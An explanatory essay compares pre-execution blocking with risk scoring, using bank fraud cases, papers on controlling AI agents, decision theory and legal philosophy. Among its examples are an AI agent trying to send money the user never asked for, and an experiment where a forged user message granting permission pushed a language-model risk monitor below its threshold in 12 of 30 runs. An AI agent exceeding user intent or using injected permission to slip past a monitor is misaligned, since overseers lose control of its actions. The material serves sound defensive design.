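# Pre-Execution Blocking and Risk Scoring as Controls over Automated Decisions

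## How an automated decision is scored, judged and carried out

Automated decision systems are programs that carry out decisions people once made one at a time, such as paying a claim, refusing a card purchase, deleting a file or suspending an account. These programs make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually want a check between a proposed action and its execution. Two designs are common. A pre-execution block prevents the action unless it passes a check. A risk score estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a person or another program then decides what to do.

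Many working systems use both pre-execution blocking and risk scoring, although the two look like alternatives. People who argue about them often have different parts of the same system in mind. The example of a frozen bank account makes these parts easier to see.

### From a payment to a frozen account

On 1 October 2025 the security software at Kroo Bank, a British bank, flagged a payment that a customer, Mr H, had been making regularly to another account in his own name. Kroo restricted his whole account at 3.20am and contacted him to ask whether the payment was genuine. It was, and Kroo lifted the restriction at 5.07pm. By then his other payments due that day had also failed, and he had to make eleven by hand. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes the case in *DRN-6048841*, its ruling against his complaint.

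The ombudsman did not describe how Kroo's software arrived at the flag, but such software is usually built in a well-known way. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains it with bank loans. A learning algorithm uses the transactions of past customers, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not, to produce a model that estimates a new applicant's probability of repayment from their transactions. The system then decides whether to lend, using that probability and the bank's other criteria. A fraud model can be built the same way, with past frauds in place of past defaults. Its output is a risk score, a number or grade that estimates how likely a harm is, and sometimes also how serious, but does not itself stop anything.

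The payments company Stripe publishes the later steps in unusual detail. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its fraud product, Radar, can give each payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. These are thresholds, scores at which the treatment of an action changes. At 75, the default treatment becomes a block, which is a verdict, an output from a short fixed list that settles what happens next. One of Stripe's sample records shows a payment with a score of 92, the verdict "blocked", and the network status "not sent to network". The network status records the enforcement, showing that the request was stopped before it reached the card network. The place where an action must pass through and can be stopped is called the enforcement point.

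The choice of threshold depends on the goals of whoever sets it as well as on the model's predictions. Stripe is retiring its old rule, which blocked payments based on a single risk score. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that merchants instead choose between settings such as "Maximize protection" and "Maximize revenue", and separate models apply their own blocking thresholds. Two shops could therefore treat equally risky payments differently. Similarly, the ombudsman in Mr H's case took the view that how much risk the bank Kroo accepted was a matter for its commercial judgement.

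A system can also reach a verdict that is never carried out. NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two jobs in *Zero Trust Architecture*, its guide to controlling access to computer systems. A policy decision point decides, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. The link between decision and enforcement failed in 2020 at Bank of America, which paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for a number of US states. The bank ran customers' reports of unauthorised transactions through an automated "Fraud Filter". If a report met any of three indicators, the bank rejected it and froze the account. But the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) records that from 4 October to 2 December 2020 the flagged accounts stayed open, contrary to the bank's intention. The bank noticed, and froze most of them around 17 December.

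An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a similar gap as common in companies' AI systems. Firms can score risk or detect anomalies, but the work continues regardless because nobody has built an enforcement point into the live path. Some designers want still more separation between verdict and execution. For financial transfers that an AI system proposes, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, 2026) does not treat an "allow" verdict as permission to execute. The verdict can only support issuing a separate grant, which the system validates again when something tries to use it.

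### How a judgement is produced, and what it does

How a system reaches a judgement is independent of what the judgement does, though talk of "rules versus scores" tends to conflate the two. The system can apply a rule whose conditions someone wrote in advance, or it can make an estimate. In either case, the judgement may inform somebody or stop the action. NIST's guide describes some access systems that require a request to meet every item on a list of criteria, and others that add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. Either kind can grant or deny access at the same checkpoint.

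Stripe's merchants can build most of the combinations themselves. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* lists as examples a rule that blocks cards issued outside the merchant's country and one that sends prepaid-card payments above $1,000 to review. A payment marked for review still goes to authorisation.

| | The judgement informs | The judgement stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A merchant's rule marks prepaid-card payments over $1,000 for review, and the payments go on to authorisation (Stripe) | A report meets one of three fixed indicators, and the bank freezes the account (CFPB) |
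| Estimate | A payment scores 68 and joins the review queue, although the card network has approved it (Stripe) | A payment scores 92 and never reaches the card network (Stripe) |

Written rules and statistical estimates can each either stop an action or only inform someone, though people who contrast blocking with scoring usually assume that rules stop things and estimates inform. A statistical model's judgement stopped the payment with a score of 92. A merchant can also set a written rule to apply to 0% of payments, which Stripe calls "shadow". Radar then evaluates the rule and reports what it would have done, but the rule doesn't affect any payments.

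Many real checks combine fixed rules with estimates. One of Stripe's built-in rules blocks a payment when the card's security code fails the issuer's check, unless the model rates the payment as low risk. *MetaPermit* (2026) combines rules and estimates in a different order, for AI agents. An AI agent is a model that acts through software, and a tool call is its request to run one named function with given parameters. In the worked example, a user called Alice has an agent that tries to send money to Eve's account, which Alice did not ask for. A language model first estimates certain facts about the call, including whether it matches the user's request. Fixed rules, applied in a fixed order, then turn those facts into a single verdict, and a gate forwards or blocks the call. The rules are deterministic, meaning that the same facts always give the same verdict, but the facts are still estimates,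 and the rules do not detect when one is wrong.

### What the block is blocking

The word "block" can refer either to stopping a harmful decision or to the harmful decision itself.

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) describes a block that protects the person affected. An online platform's software proposes to suspend a user's account because the user has drawn repeated automated flags and resembles known abusers, and the model's confidence is high. The check applies to the suspension, so "allow" means that the user loses the account. Lavi's check blocks the suspension because nobody has verified the context. Someone may have compromised the user's device, or a group may have coordinated its reports.

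The block itself harmed Mr H, but Bank of America's customers fared much worse. After they reported unauthorised transactions, the bank cut them off from their benefits, in some cases for months. The CFPB lists evictions, foreclosures and car repossessions among the consequences for people with frozen accounts. Before launch, the bank had written in an internal presentation that proper fraud findings would need a detailed review of each account, which the volume made "unmanageable". The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* reports the total that regulators later fined the bank.

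A block meant to protect a customer can also harm her. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer, whom it calls Isabel, who was buying cryptocurrency. In August 2025 her bank suspected a scam and blocked her card and internet banking to protect her. She said this left her without money for essential living expenses, and the bank did not answer her questions until she complained five days later. The ombudsman scheme thought the bank's suspicion was reasonable but its communication was poor, and Isabel accepted $500.

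The advice "when in doubt, block" has opposite results for Mr H depending on where the bank installs the check. When there is doubt, a check on payments delays the payment, while a check on freezes keeps the account open. A bank that is very cautious about payments will therefore be quick to freeze accounts. Kroo restricted the account first and asked questions afterwards. A control in Lavi's sense would have had to come between the flag and the freeze.

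### More outcomes than allow and deny

Few systems return only a yes or no. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes software that sits between an AI agent and its tools and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Only "allow" and "warn" let the action execute, so a safety report that counted warnings as interventions would include actions that went ahead. "Review" withholds the action and passes it to a human or a second policy.

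AgentTrust reports a risk grade, from none to critical, separately from the verdict, along with a confidence figure. On 300 test scenarios that Yang had labelled, the software gave the expected verdict 95.0% of the time but the expected risk grade only 73.7% of the time. In at least 64 scenarios, it gave the expected verdict but not the expected grade. This is some evidence that the verdict is easier to get right than the grade, although Yang wrote both the labels and the rules.

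The same verdict can mean different things in different systems. A payment that Stripe sends to review may already be approved, while an action that AgentTrust sends to review has not yet happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines "escalate", one of its six possible outcomes, as stopping the agent's execution until a human, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow replies. Lavi treats deferring, escalating and asking for more information as separate ways of not acting. Systems also differ in what they do when the check itself breaks. AgentTrust falls back on review, whereas Stripe labels the payment "unknown risk" and authorises it.

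ISACA lists a partial outcome, "constrain", alongside allowing and stopping. The system goes ahead in a reduced form, for instance with sensitive fields masked. India's central bank has proposed something similar for suspected cyber fraud. According to the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026), banks would freeze only the disputed funds, and customers would have 20 days to prove their transactions before a referral to the police. Mr H similarly argued that doubts about one payment did not justify restricting his whole account, but the Financial Ombudsman Service found that Kroo's terms entitled it to do so.

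### False blocks and missed harms

Any check can fail by stopping a harmless action (a false block) or by letting a harmful one through (a missed harm). In Mr H's case, the ombudsman noted that wrongly flagged payments annoy customers and that the bank may have to refund the frauds it misses.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false blocks. In an invented example, 1,000 payments reach a bank in a morning and 10 of them are fraudulent. With the threshold at 75, the bank stops 20 payments, 8 of them fraudulent, which makes 12 false blocks and 2 missed harms. With the threshold at 65, it stops 50 payments, 9 of them fraudulent, which makes 41 false blocks and 1 missed harm. The lower threshold catches one more fraud but blocks 29 more legitimate payments.

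The error rate also depends on the denominator. At the threshold of 75, the 12 false blocks are about 1.2% of the 990 legitimate payments but 60% of the 20 blocked payments. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses the second denominator, defining the error of blocking as the share of blocked payments that were legitimate. It defines the error of approving as the share of approved payments that were fraudulent.

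Deng's framework uses both thresholds. The system approves payments with scores up to the lower one, blocks those from the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. In the example, the analyst reviews 30 payments, 1 of which is fraudulent. If the analyst always judges correctly, the bank ends up with 12 false blocks and 1 missed harm. Real banks don't have such clear counts. Deng points out that the truth about a payment often arrives much later, through disputes and investigations, and that the bank's own decisions affect which outcomes it learns about. Deng therefore separates the ranking of payments from the authority to act on that ranking, since a score can order cases sensibly even when recent evidence is too thin to let software act alone.

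Whether an error counts as a false block or a missed harm depends on the action being checked. Kroo's software was checking payments, and it produced a false block. If Kroo had also run a check on freezes, and that check had allowed this freeze, allowing it would have counted as a missed harm.

People who build, regulate and study these systems disagree about three questions. The first is whether a blocking verdict differs in kind from a score or is simply a score with a threshold attached. Stripe's payment at 92 offers some support for both views. The second is what a mechanism must guarantee to count as a control, given that a bank's filter could return verdicts for two months without freezing anything. The third concerns accountability, which is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Here the question is who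 owes Mr H that explanation, and whether the answer depends on whether the software blocks his payments itself or only gives a score to someone who does.

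## The view that a blocking verdict differs in kind from a score

A score can lead to a block, as it did when Stripe's software stopped the payment that scored 92, so if verdicts and scores differ in kind, the difference must lie elsewhere. Lavi argues for a difference based on how conditions combine, while several designers of controls for AI agents base theirs on what an auditor can check afterwards. An older argument, from legal philosophy, concerns what a decision does to the reasons behind it.

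### Conditions that nothing can offset

Lavi's rule allows an action only if none of its required conditions has failed. In symbols, Cᵢ(a) is 1 if action a meets condition i and 0 if it does not, and the system allows a exactly when no Cᵢ(a) equals 0. The rule is non-compensatory, meaning that doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another.

Lavi contrasts this with an additive score, which multiplies each condition by a weight, adds up the results and allows the action if the total reaches a threshold. Additive scores are compensatory, because an action that fails a light condition can still pass by meeting the heavy ones. Lavi presents a non-equivalence theorem, under which a score can allow an action that the strict rule stops, and a corollary that no choice of weights can make an additive score reproduce the strict rule.

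To test this with invented numbers, suppose the platform in Lavi's example of the suspended user checks whether it has evidence of abuse (weight 0.5), whether its published rules provide for suspension (0.3), and whether anyone has verified the context (0.2). The suspension goes ahead if the total is at or above the threshold.

| What fails | Total | Score with threshold 0.7 | Score with threshold 0.9 | Lavi's strict rule |
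|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Verified context | 0.8 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Basis in the rules | 0.7 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Evidence of abuse | 0.5 | Block | Block | Block |

With the threshold at 0.7, the platform suspends a user whose context nobody has verified, which is the failure described in Lavi's theorem. Raising the threshold to 0.9 with the same weights gives the same decisions as the strict rule in every row. (An action that fails two conditions scores even lower.) So the theorem holds for some additive scores, but the corollary is too strong as worded.

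Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, a paper on combining several checks over one AI agent, shows that an additive score can let a completely failed condition through if and only if the threshold is at or below the total weight minus the smallest weight. In the example, that limit is 1.0 minus 0.2, or 0.8. Besanson had made much the same mistake as Lavi in an early draft, which claimed that a very broad class of scores must let some failures through. Besanson withdrew the claim after a reviewer gave a counterexample with three conditions of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5. A single failure there leaves a score of at most 2, so every failure blocks.

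Lavi's reply to this kind of counterexample is that such a score has become a constraint system. That description seems right, because at a threshold of 0.9 the differences between the weights no longer affect any decision, and the platform could swap the 0.5 with the 0.2. But the reply is a weak defence of the corollary. If a score stops counting as a score once it behaves strictly, then "no score can be strict" is true by definition and is no help to a designer.

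Part of the difference remains, because the score's strictness is fragile. Under Lavi's rule, a new condition is binding as soon as someone adds it, but under the score it may not be. Suppose the platform adds a fourth condition, that the user has received notice, with a weight of 0.1, scales the other weights down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and leaves the threshold unchanged. A user who received no notice now scores exactly 0.9 and loses the account.

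Partial failures cause a similar problem. Besanson's checks can return "escalate", which is supposed to hold the action but counts as 0.25 in the sum. In the three-condition example, a threshold of 0.82 is high enough to block any complete failure. But if the context check returns "escalate", the total is 0.85 and the suspension goes ahead. Besanson found that such results made the formula fail in 25 of 800 random trials.

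Besanson also points out that taking the lowest of the checks' scores, instead of their sum, avoids the problem whatever the weights. The lowest score here would be 0.25, and no success on another check could raise it. The lowest score is still a number with a threshold, so a system can use numbers without allowing compensation, which comes from adding the conditions up.

Designers do make this mistake in practice. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's login credentials scores only 0.38 if nothing else is wrong with it, so it is neither quarantined nor reviewed.

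Zabolotnii then applied the vendor's weights and threshold to file changes proposed by an AI coding agent. The score let through 56 of the 63 changes that the system should have blocked. No single warning sign weighed enough to reach the 0.6 threshold, so the score caught only changes that set off two at once. With a much lower threshold, chosen in hindsight, the score matched the strict rule on every case. Because a higher score here means more risk, the threshold must be no greater than the smallest weight for any single warning sign to block a change.

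Zabolotnii wrote both the strict checks and the test cases, so the strict rule's perfect result on those 63 changes is weak evidence of its quality. On a second set, written by an AI model that had not seen the checks, the strict rule and the tuned score let through the same 35 of 79 bad changes. If no detector flags a problem, the way the system combines them does not matter, and good conditions are equally hard to write for both designs.

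Required conditions are probably easiest to defend when they have nothing to do with predicting harm. *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*, an essay by Ciappa, an independent systems architect, gives the example of a letter denying someone a benefit. Sending the letter without proper authority violates due process, however well it is phrased. More evidence that the denial is correct does not supply the missing authority, so adding the two together would be a category error.

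An experiment that Zabolotnii cites shows a practical reason for keeping a blocking verdict separate from a risk score. A language model scored the risk of each of an agent's tool calls from 0 to 10, and any call scoring 3 or more had to wait for a human decision. When the researchers inserted a fake user message granting permission, the average score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs it fell below the threshold. The forged permission worked because the model read it in the same text it used to estimate the risk. A separate check of authority against a source the agent could not write to would not have had this weakness.

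The substantive objection is that strict rules prevent trade-offs that people sometimes ought to make. A rule that doesn't allow Isabel's need for money to be weighed against her bank's suspicion of a scam will get some cases like hers wrong. Zabolotnii concedes that strict blocking can do harm, for instance by delaying medical care. A decision theorist would add that calling a condition "required" just means assigning a very large penalty to its failure.

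Designers usually make only a few conditions strict and leave the rest to estimates. *RATION* (2026) does this for AI agents. If a tool call breaks an explicit rule, the system blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If the call would only exceed a threshold for unusual behaviour, the system holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. A limit of 10 file reads would rise to 15, then to 22.5. The explicit rules never loosen this way, so the designers evidently regard rules and thresholds as different things, even though both can stop a call for a moment.

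*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) instead requires an action to satisfy every hard rule and stay below a risk ceiling, and uses usefulness and cost only to rank the actions that are left. The ceiling is a threshold on a score, but it is also a strict requirement that no amount of usefulness can override. Lavi's distinction therefore separates requiring every condition to hold from weighing conditions against each other, and a risk score can be used in either way.

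### What an auditor can check

Someone who challenges a decision months later needs to find out whether the system followed its own rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that this can be checked only if the policy is deterministic. If the same facts could lead to a block one day and permission the next, rerunning the policy would prove nothing, and nobody could verify the log.

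Under the framework's own definition, a policy returns a score, so the framework is not an argument for verdicts over scores. A policy takes in the agent's identity, its past actions, its proposed next action, and some shared facts about other agents, and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed action would break the policy. For example, if an agent has read material with sensitivity 3 out of 5 and now tries to send something outside the organisation, the policy on data leaving the organisation returns 0.6. An auditor with the same records will get the same number. Ordinary access control, which answers only yes or no, is the special case in which the number is always 0 or 1.

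*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) provides a second example from the same field. The protocol adds up a risk score between 0 and 100 and blocks according to thresholds. The same inputs always produce the same score, so determinism cannot be what separates verdicts from scores.

The way Kaptein and colleagues combine policies also bears on Lavi's argument. They calculate the overall score, the probability that at least one policy is broken, as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with one factor for each policy. If one policy returns 1, the total is 1 regardless of the others, so a certain violation works as a veto. A low score from one policy never lowers a high score from another, but small scores accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a total of about 0.65, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues list this accumulation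 among their open problems. They also acknowledge that the scores in their own software represent how serious a concern is, and that nobody has yet checked them against real rates of violation. An auditor can therefore reproduce a score of 0.6 without knowing whether 60% of such actions are violations.

Fatmi (2026) takes a stricter position in *Faramesh*, which describes software of the same name that sits between AI agents and the tools they use. For every proposed action, the software returns "permit", "defer" or "deny", and Fatmi explicitly rules out any intermediate or probabilistic result. Only "permit" lets the action execute. If the software cannot reach a decision, it returns "deny".

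To make its decisions repeatable, Faramesh first rewrites each request in a standard form, so that three differently worded requests to send the same email produce identical records. It then evaluates the record against a particular version of the policy and a snapshot of the system's state, and logs the record, policy version and snapshot with the decision. In Fatmi's sample log, the software defers an email. Replaying the record with the same policy and state gives "defer" again, while replaying it with a stricter policy gives "deny". When a human approves a deferred action, the approval changes the recorded state, and the software evaluates the action again rather than releasing it directly.

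A closed list of answers helps an auditor, because a log entry of "deny" shows what should have happened, while an entry of 0.6 does not unless the log also records the threshold in force. With Yang's software, by comparison, the reader has to know that the verdict controls execution and the risk grade beside it does not. However, Fatmi's design restricts only the output of the evaluation. The input can include approvals and statements from third parties as part of the system's state, and nothing in the design seems to prevent one of those statements from being a risk score.

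Verdicts have another advantage in audit because they can include the reason for the decision. Under Wu's scheme for financial transfers, a denial names the first condition that failed, in a fixed order that begins with malformed requests and goes on to whether the action matches what the user intended. It also includes a derivation that an outsider can check. A total score is less informative. In the suspension example, 0.5 could mean that the platform had no evidence of abuse, or that it had evidence but lacked both a basis in its rules and a verified context, which would give the user very different grounds for complaint. The simple remedy is to log the parts of the score as well as the sum. Zabolotnii cautions that the name of the failed check does not explain why a model judged that the check had failed, and this applies to verdicts too.

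The main objection to the audit argument is that some random decisions can be audited. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discusses airport searches in Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*. Suppose 5% of passengers, chosen at random, will be searched. A passenger who is picked has no obvious way to tell whether the choice was random or an official disliked the look of her. In Felten's solution, as Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes it, the airport authority chooses a random value each morning and commits to it before the checkpoint opens, as if sealing it in an envelope. At the end of the day, the public opens the envelope and checks that the selections follow from the value inside.

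This works only if the random value is recorded. Joshua Kroll, another computer scientist, illustrates the point on the LSE's blog with a computerised lottery. If the lottery takes its randomness from the time of day or someone's mouse movements, a reviewer who has the complete code but not those inputs cannot reproduce the draw.

Defenders of determinism can accept all of this. Once the envelope is open, the value inside fixes the selections, so the procedure is deterministic given everything it depended on. They would then require the log to contain every input that could have changed the result. Kaptein and colleagues take a similar approach to AI judges. If one language model evaluates another's behaviour, they record the evaluation as a step in the history, and the deterministic policy uses that record.

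In Zabolotnii's study, two sessions of a language model labelled 72 proposed actions as allowed, blocked or needing review. Anyone can recheck the counts from the saved labels, but nobody can repeat the labelling itself, because the exact model version and settings were not available. A log of this kind can prove that a verdict followed from a recorded judgement, but not that the judgement was sound, or even that the same model would make it again.

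Secrecy also complicates auditing, because a bank that published its fraud model would help fraudsters. Kroll's work, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, partly solves this problem. It combines commitments like Felten's envelope with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A bank could use it to show that it had applied one policy to all its customers while keeping the policy secret. This would work equally well for a score. On the whole, the audit argument is a good reason to record inputs, thresholds and policy versions, but only a modest reason to prefer verdicts.

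### Reasons that a decision replaces

In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished legal rules from legal principles in a way that closely fits Lavi's contrast. Rules apply in an all-or-nothing way. If the law requires three witnesses for a will, a will with two is invalid, even if the signature is clear and the family is content. Principles have weight. "No one should profit from their own wrong" counts in favour of a result, sometimes heavily, but other considerations can outweigh it, and it remains a principle even when they do. On this reading, Lavi's required conditions are rules, and each input to an additive score resembles a principle.

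Dworkin's best-known example is also a problem for the distinction. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The will was valid and the statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong. H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin was criticising, later replied that if a principle can defeat a rule, the rule was never all-or-nothing. Shapiro's *Hart-Dworkin Debate* quotes a passage in which Hart also denies having held that law contains only all-or-nothing rules.

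Dworkin answered that a full statement of a rule includes its exceptions, so a statute with an exception for murderers is still an all-or-nothing rule. This answer is not very satisfying for courts, because the judges in *Riggs* wrote the exception after the murder. It works better for software, because a program's exceptions are all in its code before a case begins. Stripe's rule on security codes is all-or-nothing in Dworkin's sense, even though a risk estimate triggers its exception for low-risk payments.

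The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a deeper version of the argument. His standard example is a dispute that two people take to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and decides. The decision gives the parties a reason to act, but they should not add it to the old reasons and weigh everything again, since that would defeat the purpose of arbitration. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's statement that an authority's decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". Raz calls such reasons pre-emptive. Replacing the original reasons also avoids counting them twice, because the arbitrator has already taken them into account.

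An analyst at a payments company such as Stripe treats the score on a payment in the review queue as one reason for suspicion and weighs it against the customer's history and perhaps a phone call. The analyst may double count evidence, for example by treating an unfamiliar device as a further reason for suspicion when the model has already raised the score because of it. If the verdict is "blocked", however, the analyst has nothing left to weigh unless someone reopens the case.

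The comparison fits "deny" better than "allow". A denial rules the action out, whereas an "allow" verdict means only that the control does not block it, and a customer whose payment passes the fraud check may still decide not to buy. Raz's account also assumes a person who could disobey. When software enforces a block, the payment fails whatever the customer thinks of the verdict. The pre-emptive reason applies to the staff who can override the block.

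Philosophers have attacked Raz's idea for decades. Moore notes in *Requiem for a Concept*, a critical lecture, that Raz kept the concept almost unchanged for 50 years. Some critics argue that supposedly pre-emptive reasons are ordinary reasons with a great deal of weight. Perry, in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, proposes the more general idea that a rule or an authority can give someone a reason to treat certain considerations as heavier or lighter than they seem. Excluding a consideration completely is then the extreme case, where its weight falls to zero. This closely parallels the additive score, where the strict rule also turned out to be an extreme setting of the flexible one.

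Raz's defenders can reply that people still have to do something different at the extreme setting. Someone who weighs reasons has to look at the case to see whether anything outweighs even a very heavy reason, while someone who treats the matter as decided does not have to look. An organisation that handles millions of payments needs most of its staff to treat matters as decided most of the time. The difference between weighing and not looking seems to be a real difference in how people work, whether or not Perry is right about the underlying structure of reasons.

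A harder objection comes from Raz's own account of when authority is legitimate. *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes his "normal justification thesis", which says roughly that one person has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that apply to them by following the first's directives than by judging alone. Suppose a fraud score is more accurate than any analyst, and analysts make more mistakes whenever they depart from it. By Raz's test, they ought to follow the score instead of weighing the reasons themselves, so a reliable enough score would pre-empt their reasons just as a verdict does.

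The best answer is that a score is not a directive. An analyst can trust a score of 78 completely and still not know whether to stop the payment, because that also depends on how much a false block or a missed fraud would cost. The analyst can follow the score as an instruction only once someone sets a threshold, such as stopping payments at 75. If anyone has authority over the analyst in Raz's sense, it is the person who set that threshold.

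## The view that a verdict is a score with a threshold

On this view, a blocking verdict is an estimate of harm compared with a threshold. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a rule for setting that threshold based on how bad it would be to block a harmless action or allow a harmful one. Anyone who blocks an action has already weighed those two mistakes against each other, at least implicitly.

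### The price of each mistake

Suppose a model gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent. A missed harm costs H and a false block costs B. If the bank allows the payment, it loses H with probability p, so its expected cost is pH. If the bank blocks the payment, it loses B only if the payment was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

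p > B / (B + H)

If a missed fraud costs $5,000 and a false block costs $50, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1%, so the bank should block a payment that is 98% likely to be genuine. Elkan (2001) gives a standard statement of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and also concludes that refusing a large card transaction can be rational even when it is probably legitimate.

Elkan's general version also counts the value of correct decisions and lets costs vary from case to case. In one example, refusing a fraudulent card transaction is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, refusal is the better choice when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23% for a $50 transaction, or about 4%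 for a $1,000 one. This threshold never falls below about 2%, because the profit on legitimate transactions also grows with the amount. A bank that uses one threshold for every transaction will be too strict with small ones or too lax with large ones.

The rule works only if p is a probability, and many scores are not. Elkan notes that one common kind of model tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 but still ranks cases in roughly the right order. The remedy is to find the threshold by testing on past cases instead of using the formula.

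The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative weight of the two errors. A bank that blocks at a 20% probability of fraud treats a missed fraud as four times as bad as a false block, and a bank that blocks at 1% treats it as 99 times as bad. Critics of a threshold can therefore argue about a specific ratio.

They could also argue about whose costs the bank has counted. The $50 for a false block might cover the bank's time on the phone but none of the customer's losses. If the bank added $450 for a customer whose other payments fail, as Mr H's did, B would be $500 and the threshold would rise from about 1% to about 9%, and the formula does not determine which value of B is right.

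### What "never allow" would mean

People often state blocking rules as absolute prohibitions, such as "never send customer records outside the company". In the cost rule, "never" has to mean that no benefit could justify the harm. The threshold therefore approaches zero as H grows without limit. With B still at $50, a harm of $500,000 gives a threshold of about 0.01%, and $50 million gives about 0.0001%. A model that learns from data will hardly ever estimate a risk of exactly zero, so the system blocks almost everything.

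Moral philosophers have run into the same difficulty with absolute duties, such as a duty never to kill an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that under uncertainty such theories risk failing in one of three ways. If the prohibition covers only violations that are certain to occur, it becomes irrelevant, because almost nothing is certain. If it covers any risk at all, it becomes absurdly demanding. If it sets a limit in between, it can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. With a limit of 5%, for example, two actions that each carry an independent 4% risk are both acceptable, but together they carry a risk of nearly 8%.

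*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that AI systems should have absolute constraints and tries to make them workable. The proposed system assesses how badly each action is expected to violate a duty and how valuable the action is. It compares actions on duty first and uses value only to break ties. To allow for small risks, it rounds the expected violation. If it rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, an action with 0.04 expected deaths counts as zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. An action with 0.06 expected deaths counts as 0.1 and loses to any action that rounds to zero, even if it is far more valuable.

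Barrington rounds the expected harm rather than the probability, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is still 1,000 expected deaths and should not be rounded to zero. To stop a system from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risk.

The absolute rule now has a threshold of 0.05 expected deaths and something close to a running total. This concedes a lot to the decision theorist. But Barrington argues that no assignment of costs can reproduce the rule. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and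 not pulling it does no harm.

If Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, he should not pull the trigger, because he would either kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. But he does not know, and the rounding above treats a 1% risk of killing her as zero, so a 1% chance of preventing many deaths favours pulling the trigger. A rule that minimises expected cost cannot reverse like this, because an option with a lower cost in every case also has a lower expected cost. So an absolute rule that tolerates small risks is not a cost threshold with a very large H. It is less clear whether this counts in the rule's favour, since most decision theorists see the reversal as a defect. Barrington argues that it would not make an AI system behave irrationally in practice.

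### Rules that test a fact

Defenders of hard rules reply more simply that many such rules involve no estimate of harm. A rule against transfers above $10,000 just compares the amount with the limit. The probability that a transfer breaks the rule is always 0 or 1, so even an infinite penalty would block only transfers over the limit.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows when such precision is possible for a program that guards the output of a language model capable of producing any finite text. The guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text violates the policy. An algorithm can easily decide, for example, whether a text contains a 16-digit number. For policies that no algorithm can decide, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The result does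 not show how often a guard would make mistakes in practice.

The decision theorist can answer that somebody still estimated the harm, but did so earlier, when choosing the limit. Elkan's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a bank knows only that 5% of card payments from new accounts are fraudulent. Every such payment has the same p and only the amounts differ, so under the cost rule the bank should refuse any above about $580. Staff would see only a rule about amounts, although it came from a probability and a set of costs. If the fraud rate later fell to 3%, the right limit would rise to about $1,770, but the written rule would stay at $580 until someone revised it.

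This is a good answer for limits that exist to reduce harm, as most payment limits do, but a much weaker one for conditions that are not predictions, such as Ciappa's requirement of proper authority.

Many important rules also depend on facts that software can only estimate, as the rules in *MetaPermit* do. For example, if a classifier estimates how likely a document is to be confidential, the designer must choose how high the estimate has to be for the document to count as confidential.

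### Turning estimates into yes or no too early

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), mainly from Google DeepMind and Google, argue in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* that many controls over AI agents make this conversion too soon. Their own control holds each tool call, works out the state the system would be in afterwards, and lets the call execute only if that state complies with the policy.

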